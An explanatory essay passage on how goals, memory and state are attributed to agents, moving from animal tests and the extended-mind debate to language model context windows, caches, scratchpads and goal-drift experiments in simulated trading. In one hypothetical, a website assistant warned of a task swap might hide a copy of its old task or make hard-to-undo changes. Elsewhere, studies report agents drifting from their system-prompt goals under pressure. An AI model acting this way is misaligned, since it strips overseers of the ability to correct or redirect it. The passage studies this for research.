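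Akam and colleagues also proposed changing the design so that the transitions sometimes reverse and A usually leads to *b*. Knowing where the last reward was is then no longer enough to choose an action. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment that used such reversals to prevent these habits. A habit could still work if its state included both which place was better and where each action currently led, with a response for each of the four combinations. The new design makes imitation harder, but no design of this kind can exclude every habit if the habit's state can include enough history.

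An older test, *outcome devaluation*, instead puts an animal in a situation for which it has had no chance to learn a response. Experimenters train the animal to press two levers for different foods, then make it ill after it eats one of the foods away from the levers. They then return it to the levers but give it no food. An animal that predicts what each lever produces will avoid the lever for the food that made it ill. An animal pressing out of habit has no reason to avoid that lever, because pressing it has never had a bad result.

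### Looking inside a language model

When behaviour fits more than one strategy, Akam and colleagues suggest using brain recordings. Researchers can inspect a language model much more thoroughly than a brain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it text grids showing walls, open cells, a goal and its own position, and asked it to choose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open squares to mazes without loops.

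The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. But when the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up on 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from other games that keys are worth having.

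They then trained *probes*, small classifiers, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly across grid sizes. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps often marked several cells near the goal's true position as the goal, but the most likely cell was on average less than two steps from that position.

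Before choosing a move, the model writes out its reasoning. The accuracy of the probe for the model's surroundings fell from 75% before this reasoning to 60% after it, while that of another probe, which predicts the next move, rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model's state therefore seems to contain more about the surroundings before it reasons and more about its next action afterwards. An observer who looked only at the later state might underestimate what the model had represented about the goal.

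Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model acted on the decoded map by comparing its moves with the best moves on that map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map, which might mean the model was pursuing the goal with a false belief about where things were.

However, the model's moves fitted the real grid even better, at about 87% on average. If the decoded map accurately represented the model's beliefs, we would expect the moves to fit the map at least as well as the grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to using only the single most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, more moves fitted the maps than the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, which weakens this evidence.

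Reading information from a model's internal state also doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*, copying activations into the original run from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching any one of three layers changed the model's move in none of 456 attempts. Patching all layers did change it, but only at the words describing the grid or just before the model answered. Patching the whole grid description at all layers is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show which internal representation guides the move.

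The study can't show whether a goal attribution depends on how much history the state includes, because the model could see the whole grid at every step. The best move depended only on the current grid, so an agent with no memory could have done perfectly. Arghal and colleagues chose this design partly to keep memory problems out of the results.

They had first tried grids in which most cells stayed hidden until the agent came within three cells of them. The model received its past moves and the full conversation, but it still retraced its steps unnecessarily, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, made similar mistakes, though it didn't run into walls. The models' reasoning focused on the current position and rarely referred to past moves. The history in their input seems to have had little influence on what they did.

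A task like the cue maze would be a better test of the choice of state. Researchers could look for the cue in the model's activations at the junction and replace it with the opposite cue. If the model then turned the other way, they would have found the part of its state that carried the relevant history. They would still have to find out whether the model's goal was to reach the food or only to follow the cue.

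## Is memory stored outside an agent part of the agent?

A seeker that carries the cue on a slip of paper has a memory only if we count the slip as part of the seeker. The same question arises for a person who writes an address in a notebook, forgets the address and later finds the way by reading the notebook. Counting the notebook as part of the person doesn't change the notebook or what the person does, but it may change the memories, beliefs and goals we attribute to them.

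### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

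If we would count a process as part of thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this rule of thumb the *parity principle*. In the video game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, but choosing and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes only about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Kirsh and Maglio, who studied the game, call this an *epistemic action*, because it changes the world to make thinking easier. A *pragmatic action*, such as filling a hole in a dam, changes the world because someone wants that change.

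Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically trusts what he reads. Otto also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. Clark uses the first three conditions to exclude a book in his home library. He also excludes Google on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find there.

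A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark answers that we could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. We don't, because this would add a step to every explanation of what she does without improving it.

This is a good answer as long as the notebook and the memory work equally well, but they can fail in different ways. Suppose Otto and Inga both see an accident, and Otto writes down the colour of a car. An experimenter might be able to distort Inga's memory of the colour, but the same trick wouldn't alter Otto's note. Clark accepts this difference and replies that whatever Otto retrieves will guide his behaviour in the same way. But to predict what he will retrieve, we have to know where he stored it.

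### Connected to a mind or part of it?

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that a causal connection to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. Nerve cells make muscles contract, but they are not part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa think we first need to know what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition must involve representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. The states of Inga's brain have such meaning, but the words "53rd Street" mean what they do because people have agreed on how to use them.

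They are right that a connection isn't enough, but Clark and Chalmers require a particular kind, in which the notebook guides Otto's behaviour as a memory would. Clark adds that the notebook doesn't have to think by itself, any more than a single neuron does. To address the point about meaning, he imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them when needed. Those words would get their meaning from convention, but we would still count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory. The proposed test also helps little with a machine in a maze, because if engineers decide what its internal memory stands for, that memory depends on convention as much as a note on paper does.

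In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler accepts that we should treat Otto's notebook and Inga's stored memories alike, but concludes that neither is part of the mind in the strict sense. The notebook affects where Otto walks only by affecting what he thinks when he reads it, so changing it while holding his current thoughts fixed makes no difference to his behaviour. The same is true of Inga's stored memories, so Gertler counts only current thoughts, feelings and sensations as strictly mental. This also avoids an odd consequence for Otto and his twin, Ingo, who share a notebook and trust each other's entries. If the notebook were part of both minds, the twins would share the very same beliefs, rather than each having similar beliefs of his own.

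Even if Gertler is right about the mind, we sometimes need the notebook to predict what Otto will do. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto but has mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook. Until the two men look up the address, we can tell that they will walk to different streets only from their notebooks.

The parity principle therefore requires us to treat similar records alike, but it doesn't determine where to draw the boundary. We could include both kinds of record, as Clark and Chalmers do, or exclude both, as Gertler does.

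### What changes when the boundary moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies the same choice in reinforcement learning. Suppose a program plays a video game, and a preprocessing step shrinks each picture from the game before a neural network chooses a move. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent, and the program makes the same moves either way.

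But the move can change the *optimal value function* $Q^*(s,a)$, which gives the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In Jiang's smallest example, there are two equally likely states, $A$ and $B$, and only one action, which earns 1 in $A$ and 0 in $B$. If preprocessing belongs to the agent, the environment provides both states, so

$$Q^*(A) = 1, \qquad Q^*(B) = 0.$$

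If preprocessing belongs to the environment and makes the two states look the same, the agent receives a single state $s$, with

$$Q^*(s) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12.$$

A learner that always predicts a reward of ½ is exactly right under the second description, but wrong by ½ every time under the first. This affects what theorists can prove about the learner. When Jiang applies a standard guarantee to both descriptions, it ensures an average reward of at least ½ under one and at least −½ under the other, even though rewards are never negative.

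The expected total reward of a fixed policy, averaged over the usual starting states, doesn't depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. We can estimate it by running the program many times and averaging its scores, without choosing a boundary. But the boundary affects the value of each state. It also affects the optimal policy and the best possible score, because an agent that receives more information may be able to do better.

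Jiang takes this to an extreme with a simulated game whose chance events come from a random number generator. If the state includes the generator's internal settings, nothing in the game is random. Suppose an agent always guesses heads on a simulated coin toss and earns 1 for a correct guess. It scores ½ on average wherever the boundary is drawn. That is the best possible score if agents can't see the generator, but an agent that could see it would score 1. Whether always guessing heads is optimal therefore depends on the boundary.

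This can mislead anyone who tries to learn from an expert. Jiang describes an expert that sees a crucial fact just before its last move, so it can always win. It has no reason to prepare for that move, so a learner that can't see the fact gains nothing by copying the expert's earlier moves. In the cue maze, an expert that could see through the walls at the junction would have no reason to look at the cue. A learner that copied the expert but couldn't see through the walls would also ignore the cue, and would find the food only half the time. Someone who thought the expert couldn't see through the walls either might wonder why an agent that wanted food ignored the only clue to where it was.

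### Can a visible path replace memory?

Martin and colleagues ask how much of an agent's memory its environment can replace. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some different observation earlier. For example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she can be sure that she has also seen it unfolded. In symbols, $o$ is an artifact of $o'$ if

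$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1$$

for some earlier time $t'$.

They prove that an agent can leave $o'$ out of its record if the record contains the artifact $o$. Let $H$ be the original history and $H'$ the same history without $o'$. Then

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H'),$$

where $I$, the *mutual information*, measures how much the history reveals about the next observation. The proof splits the information in $H$ into the information in $H'$ and whatever $o'$ adds to it. Since the artifact already determines $o'$, it adds nothing.

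The proof requires the artifact to show both that the agent observed $o'$ and when it did. A slip of paper with the cue on it meets this requirement in the maze, because the cue always appears at the first step. Alice's folded page may not meet it, because the page doesn't show how long ago she folded it.

In the experiments, simulated agents had to find an unmarked goal in a 13 by 13 grid. Each cell displayed a slightly different pattern of random dots, and the agents couldn't see the walls or their own position. They received a reward of 1 each time they reached the goal. Martin and colleagues compared grids with and without a visible path, using learners of different sizes, and ran each combination thirty times.

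The clearest result came from a simple linear learner that could see the shortest path. With 16 adjustable weights per action, it reached the goal about 6,467 times on average, compared with about 1,921 times for a learner with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

The benefit depended on the path and the learner. A random path didn't help a learner with 16 weights, which reached the goal about 146 times with the path and 184 times without it. But a learner with 256 weights and a random path did better than one with 400 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues also tested DQN, a learner based on a neural network, and found that a misleading path, which led towards the goal and then turned away, never allowed a smaller network to significantly outperform a larger one without a path.

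These results show that a helpful environment can reduce the capacity a learner needs, but it is less clear that the environment is acting as memory. Each linear learner had as many weights as pixels it could see. A learner with 16 weights saw only the middle of its current cell, so the experiment changed how much the learner could see along with its capacity. The experimenters also drew the paths before the agent arrived, so the paths couldn't record where the agent had been.

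In the last experiment, the agents left their own fading trails. The linear learner with 256 weights and a trail reached the goal about 7,599 times, significantly more than the 6,434 times for a learner with 400 weights and no trail. But Martin and colleagues found a significant effect only at this size. The learner with 400 weights was also unusually easy to beat, because it did worse than a learner with 256 weights and no trail, which reached the goal about 6,842 times. DQN failed to learn a good policy in this setting. The evidence that agents can use their own trails as memory is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they benefit from a path someone else has drawn.

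The agents left a trail wherever they went, and some benefited from it, but they were learning only to reach the goal and got no reward for leaving trails. Someone who saw an agent laying and following trails might think it wanted them.

### A notebook in the maze

We can examine this possible mistake using the memoryless machine that writes down the cue. Suppose it spends one step at the entrance writing L or R in a notebook, then follows that letter at the junction.

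Researchers have placed such a memory both inside the agent and outside it. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the agent consists of a set of memory bits and an inner learner that can read and change them. *The act of remembering* (2020) treats a similar memory as part of the environment and gives the agent extra actions, such as "write 1" and "write 0". Both papers conclude that, with a suitable memory, an agent that reacts only to its current input can do as well as the best agent that uses its whole history.

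One bit of memory is enough in the maze. The machine has four possible rules for turning the cue into a letter and four for turning the letter into a direction, so there are 16 combinations. Two of them always lead to the food, because the machine can either write the correct letter and follow it or write the opposite letter and turn the opposite way. If the notebook is inside the boundary and we look only at how the agent responds to cues, both combinations are the same behaviour, following the cue.

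If the notebook is outside the agent, writing in it is an action, and the machine may seem to want the page to match the cue. This goal perfectly predicts what the machine writes, as pseudo-terminal goals often do. But if we retrained the machine to read L as "turn right", it would need to write the opposite letter to find the food. We could also display the cue at the junction. If the machine can learn and prefers to get food sooner, it will then stop writing, because writing only delays the food. A machine that wanted a matching page for its own sake might keep writing.

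In Clark and Chalmers' terms, the machine's writing is an epistemic action, because it helps the machine find the food. If we count the notebook as part of the agent, the agent is pausing at the entrance to memorise the cue, rather than taking an outward action. Similarly, when a Scrabble player rearranges the letter tiles to look for words, Clark and Chalmers count this as part of the player's thinking.

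Moving the boundary changes several descriptions of the machine but not its goal of finding food:

| What we describe | Notebook inside the agent | Notebook outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent remembers the cue | The agent has no memory |
| Writing the letter | Memorising | Changing the environment |
| Halfway down the corridor, with the notebook closed | The agent already believes that the food is on one side | The agent has no belief about the side until it reads the page |
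| Someone changes L to R | The agent's memory is now wrong | The agent receives misleading evidence |
| Goal | Finding food | Finding food |
| Average reward, without discounting | 1 | 1 |

The goal of getting food stays the same because the food and the arms of the maze are in the environment under both descriptions. Each run therefore earns the same reward under either one, as Jiang's result implies. But a goal about the page is a goal to change something in the world if the notebook is outside the agent, and a goal for the agent itself to be in a certain state if the notebook is inside.

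Even when the goal is the same, the boundary can affect how well the agent seems to pursue it. If the pen breaks and writes L after either cue, the machine always turns left and finds the food half the time, for an average reward of ½. If the agent includes the pen and the notebook, it saw the cue and could have averaged 1 by using it, so its low score looks like evidence against a desire for food. But if the agent is only the part that reads the page and steers, it always receives the same letter and can't average more than ½, so its low score is no more evidence against that desire than it would be if the agent had forgotten the cue.

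The narrower boundary is more useful here for predicting what will happen when someone repairs the pen. While the pen is broken, we can't tell a steering part that follows the page from one that has jammed to the left. After the repair, the one that follows the page will find the food on every run, while the jammed one will still find it only half the time.

The narrower boundary is also useful if other agents can alter the notebook. Clark discusses an objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny that anyone may tamper with records in a shared space, so agents that rely on them often need to guard against deception. The same is true of the files in which some language model agents keep notes. If the machine learns to check its page against other evidence, it no longer trusts the page automatically, in the way that Otto trusts his notebook. We can then predict its behaviour better by treating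 the page as evidence that the machine may reject. But if the machine always trusts the page and nobody interferes with it, we predict the same turns with either boundary.

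## What counts as the state of a language model agent?

A language model produces text one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. A sampler picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An agent built on such a model is a program that repeats this loop and treats some of the tokens as commands, such as to open a file or buy a share. The program carries out each command and adds the result to the text.

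At least four things could count as the state of a language model agent: the text the model receives, the intermediate results it stores while processing that text, the notes it writes while reasoning, and the files it can reopen later.

### The text in the window

The *context window* is the stretch of text that a model can receive at once. Let $x$ be the text in the window, $v$ a possible next token and $\theta$ the weights. While the model writes without interruption and the window has room,

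$$P(\text{next text is } xv \mid \text{everything so far}) = p_\theta(v \mid x).$$

With fixed weights and a fixed sampler, the system is a *Markov chain* whose states are texts. It has no outside actions, and the probabilities of its next state depend only on its current state. The source of a text doesn't affect the next token's probabilities, so they are the same whether the model wrote the text itself or another model did.

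When a user or a tool adds to the text, the text is no longer enough to predict the whole process, because the user's next message may depend on things outside the context window. But the model's own choice of token still depends only on the text.

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has more than $10^{510{,}000}$ possible full windows. Until the window fills up, the text only gets longer, so no state occurs twice and the states form a tree, as histories do. Once the window is full, the program has to remove something. If it drops the oldest tokens and reprocesses the rest from scratch, two conversations that differed only in their opening lines reach the same state once those lines are dropped.

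### Stored computation

For each token, every layer of a transformer computes *key* and *value* vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the key to an index entry, which shows what kind of information is available, while the value holds the information itself. At later tokens, the model compares a *query* with all earlier keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. The program saves the keys and values in a *KV cache* so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

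The cache can be very large. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from the 101st token to the 100 before it, each carrying 128 numbers. That makes about eight million numbers, while a hundred tokens from Llama's vocabulary contain at most 1,700 bits. Yet in the standard case the cache $C$ adds no information to the text, because it is a function of the text and the weights:

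$$C = f_\theta(x), \qquad P(v \mid x, C) = P(v \mid x).$$

Anyone who has the text and the weights can rebuild the cache.

We can still learn things from the cache that we would miss by reading the text. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude, a model from Anthropic, had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the new line, its activations already represented the word "rabbit", and this representation steered the words that led up to the rhyme. The word "rabbit" wasn't in the text, but the model would form the same plan if we ran it again on the same text. Companies rely on this when they move a conversation to another server. They usually send only the text, and the new server rebuilds the cache with tiny rounding differences.

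A different model can't use the old cache, and it may form a different plan from the same text. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a second model that takes over after "His hunger" and ends the line with "habit" instead. So the text is an adequate state only while the weights stay the same.

Even with fixed weights, the cache can contain information that the recent text lacks. In some models, each layer attends to only the last few thousand tokens, and the program discards older cache entries. Older text can still have an effect, because the model computed the remaining entries while earlier ones were still available. With a span of 4,000 tokens and 30 layers, a trace of one token could in principle travel about 120,000 tokens. Rebuilding the cache from only the last 4,000 tokens of text would lose such traces.

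Other programs compress the cache by rounding its numbers or dropping entries that seem unimportant. The model may then be unable to distinguish two texts that it could tell apart with the full cache.

Recurrent models store a fixed quantity of numbers instead of a growing cache. They update these numbers after each token and don't process the token again. As the text gets longer, more and more possible histories map to the same limited set of agent states. Unless someone has saved the text, the numbers are the only record of it.

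### The scratchpad

Many models write out their reasoning in a *scratchpad* before they answer. Each token of the reasoning is an action, because the sampler selects it from several options, and also part of the next state, because the model receives it as input. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing down intermediate results lets it complete longer calculations. The activations can change considerably during the reasoning, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports for grid mazes.

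If the sampler always takes the most probable token, the scratchpad resembles the cache. The weights and the earlier text already determine every word of the reasoning, so writing it down adds no information. If the sampler chooses at random, the scratchpad also records the results of those choices.

Suppose an assistant has two equally urgent jobs and writes that it will start with the first. We delete this sentence and rerun the model many times from the point where the sentence began. If the model picks each job about half the time, the earlier state, including the cache, had not settled which job it would do first. The intention to start with the first job arose with the sentence, or with the random choices that led to it.

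Some programs delete the reasoning after each answer to save space. The assistant then loses any plan that it didn't repeat in the answer, even though the conversation continues.

### An assistant with a task file

Suppose a company uses an assistant to maintain its website. Every morning, a program starts the model with an empty context window and an instruction to open a task file and continue the task in it. The file contains the words "make the website load faster". The assistant reads them, plans in its scratchpad to compress the images first, and starts work. At noon, the program clears the window and restarts the model with the same instruction. One day, a manager replaces the task with "make the website cheaper to run", which may require the opposite actions, such as removing servers that the assistant added for speed.

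The goal we attribute to the assistant, and what happens to it, depend on the boundary:

| What we count as the agent | Goal during the first task | If someone swaps the file | If the program clears the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Doing whatever task the text contains | The agent stays the same and later receives a different instruction | The agent stays the same |
| Weights and context, without the scratchpad | A faster website | The goal stays the same until the assistant reopens the file | The goal disappears until the assistant reopens the file |
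| The same with the scratchpad | A faster website, starting with the images | The old goal and plan remain until the assistant reopens the file | The goal and the plan disappear |
| The same with the files | A faster website, even overnight | The agent now contains two conflicting goals, one in the window and one in the file | The goal survives, and so does the plan if the assistant saved it |

The best boundary depends on how far ahead we want to predict. If the manager swaps the file at eleven and the assistant doesn't reopen it before noon, we can predict the assistant's behavior for the next hour from its context window and for the afternoon from the file. We can use the goal in the first row to predict both periods, but only if we also know which text the model will receive.

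We can't tell from any choice of boundary whether the assistant cares about the website's speed or about following the file. Either goal would lead it to do the same work until someone swaps the file. We could find out more by warning the assistant at eleven that the manager will swap the file at noon. If it wants a fast website whatever its instructions are, it has a reason to hide a copy of the old task or to make changes that are hard to undo, which it wouldn't have if it wants to do whatever the file contains at the time.

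*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a real system, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, that has this kind of memory. Each of its simulated characters had a written description and a *memory stream*, a growing record of its experiences. One description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character tended to act in ways that would make the party a success. The system also considered a character's goals when deciding whether a new observation deserved attention. To predict the party, we need the character's description and memories, since we can't learn from the weights alone which character wants to give one.

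### Goals about text and goals about the world

If the sampler always takes the most probable token, the assistant perfectly pursues the goal of writing exactly what it writes. This goal singles out one policy, so the assistant would get the maximum score for it on MEG, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. The restrictions that exclude trivial goals elsewhere don't exclude this one while the context window contains the full transcript. A reward that depends only on the current state, or a goal about the final state, can still favor one exact sequence of words.

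A goal about the website's loading time doesn't have this problem. An enormous number of transcripts lead to a loading time of one second, and all of them must count as equally good under the goal. We can also use the goal to predict what the assistant will do in new situations. If someone puts a huge video on the front page, we expect the assistant to shrink or move it, although no earlier text mentions a video.

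Goals about the world can also become trivial if they are detailed enough. If the web server logs every command it receives, a goal about the log's exact contents can single out one sequence of commands, just as a goal about the printout could in Turner's pixel example.

Under Turner's criterion, an agent's implementation determines its states. During the assistant's morning, the state is the whole history, because the engineers built the system to give the model the full transcript. Most goals over such states don't favour any particular action. At noon, the transcript disappears and only the files remain. Many different mornings can leave the same files, so histories that diverged can lead to the same state. The criterion therefore assigns different kinds of state to a model in the middle of a session and to the program that runs it day after day. We have to decide which of them is the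 agent before we can use the implementation to identify its states.

### Which part has the goal?

Under some definitions, a language model by itself is not an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, and keep a representation of the environment's state between interactions. A model that processes each input independently does not meet the third requirement.

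This clearly excludes the weights, but chatbots are harder to classify. Each run of the model is independent of the previous ones, yet the program around it supplies the whole conversation every time. The system has a memory only if we count the part that stores the conversation as part of the system. The website assistant, together with its files, meets all three requirements.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, also contrasts a stateless model with an agent that runs the model in a lasting loop. An ordinary program that manages servers follows rules a developer wrote in advance, whereas Foster's agents work out what to do while running. Foster acknowledges that the model is a fixed function when it runs. These claims are compatible if we treat texts and states of the website as two different kinds of state. The assistant has one fixed policy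 over texts, but it has one policy over website states when the goal in the file is speed and another when the goal is savings, and no developer wrote either of those website policies.

Interpretationists ask only whether beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well, so they don't start with a list of components. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that even very simple creatures could pass this test. Goldstein and Lederman, whose argument Beckmann and Butlin summarise, use the test to find the right boundary. They look for something whose behaviour we can predict with a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They think the model as a whole fails this test.

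The same weights may be making one company's website faster and another's cheaper at the same moment. One simple desire, "it wants to do whatever task the text contains", covers both companies, but we can't use it to predict what will happen to either website until we look at the text. This is a better argument against stopping at the weights than the difference between the two tasks.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the things we talk to as *quasi-agents* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether they have real minds. Beckmann and Butlin set out the four candidates he considers:

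- The *model* is an abstract function. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones.
- A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware that runs the model. One conversation may pass through machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine may handle many conversations at once.
- A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware.
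- A *thread* is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last. They may use different models.

Chalmers chooses the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, because a new model has to replace the entire cache with its own representations. They think a conversation that switches models probably involves two minds in succession.

Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates and regards the lasting conversation partner as an illusion, a position Keeling and Street (2026) call illusionism about characters. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, where even detailed notes don't make the doctors one person. Birch also argues that a model's internal state at one step does little to determine its state at the next, because the sampler chooses each token at random.

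*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the doctors have different brains and experiences, whereas successive runs of a model share the same weights and text. It compares the sampler to someone who lists possible activities, gives each a probability, and does whichever one comes up. This person still acts on their own list. The reply could go further, because each sampled token is added to the text, and the old text and the new token together determine the next state.

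We can attribute goals without settling this dispute. A patient who never sees the same doctor twice can still predict that the next one will continue the treatment in the notes. Similarly, when the program clears the assistant's window at noon, it carries over none of the text of the morning's conversation, so both the virtual instance and the thread seem to end. The afternoon's assistant still works on the website's speed because the task is in the file. A goal can therefore outlast every entity on Chalmers's list except the model, which never had that particular goal.

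Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates that involve a *persona*, a stable character such as the helpful assistant that chatbots play by default. One is a persona within a single conversation, and the other is a persona the model has across many conversations. As evidence that personas have a basis inside the model, they cite Lu and colleagues, who asked three models to play 275 roles and recorded their average activations in each. Four directions in activation space accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, while it took eight and 19 directions in the other two.

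A second experiment, by Gilg and colleagues, bears more directly on goals. They found a direction in a model's activations that indicated how much it preferred a task. For the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil character, the signal became strong for phishing. The same weights can therefore support opposite preferences. A persona is a much coarser state than the full text. Knowing the persona may help us predict which tasks the assistant will refuse, but it won't help us determine whether today's task is speed or cost.

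### Does a longer history weaken a goal?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. They had agents manage a simulated investment fund and used the *system prompt*, an instruction at the start of the text, to give each agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The agents then received emails and news articles with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change.

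The first drift score compares the share of the budget that went into the right stocks with the share in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt telling the models this was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

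In a harder version, the agents first had to pursue profit as a means to reducing emissions later, then notice that this phase was over and switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and took up more than 90,000 tokens.

A second score measured whether the agents sold the stocks they had bought in the first phase. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku's new purchases almost always fit its goal, but it kept more of the old stocks as the first phase got longer. The portfolio persists outside the text, like a file. It shows that the agent only partly returned to its goal, which an observer would miss by looking only at new purchases.

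Arike and colleagues also tested whether the length of the history or its content caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in almost every case, so length alone caused little of it. They then kept the users' messages but replaced all the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these strings, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

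The second result is weaker evidence about goals. Most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that answers with nonsense gets the maximum score because it buys nothing, even though it has stopped pursuing its goal without adopting the other one.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a different score:

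$$\mathrm{GD}_t = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts invested in each kind of stock at step $t$. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. An agent that buys the wrong stocks and later replaces them all returns to a score of zero. The earlier score for purchases would still include the mistake, because it adds up investments over time. The two scores can therefore give different results about whether the same agent has drifted, since this one depends only on the present state and the purchase score depends on part of the history.

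All the models except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave them the text of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually seemed to recognise the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal.

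Since a model's choices depend only on the text and its weights, this handover puts the new model in a state it would almost never reach by itself. We would therefore learn little about how it behaves after a handover from watching its own runs. The results also bear on whether the agent is the thread or the virtual instance. Some drift passed from one model to another through the text, as we might expect if the thread were the agent, but whether this happened depended on the new model's weights.

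Another of their experiments resembles swapping the assistant's task file. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without adding a message to announce the change. In the resulting text, the agent appeared to have been told to cut emissions and to have bought for profit ever since. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too. Someone who treated the system prompt as the whole state would have predicted that every model would switch.

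A single text can also contain two competing instructions. When the system prompt gave profit as the goal and the user asked for low emissions in the next message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and the standard Claude usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more than any model except the two GPT models, yet it was one of the most prone to drift, so resistance to drift did not depend in any simple way on which instruction a model followed.

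Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over a run with pressure.

Whether any goal changed in these experiments depends on what we count as the agent. Each model's weights stayed the same during its run, so its policy for responding to text never changed. If the agent is the weights alone, drift shows that this policy was never simply "follow the system prompt". If the agent also includes the text, we can say that its goal changed as the text grew.

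### Unable, or not trying?

An agent may also fall short of its goal because it lacks the necessary skills. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

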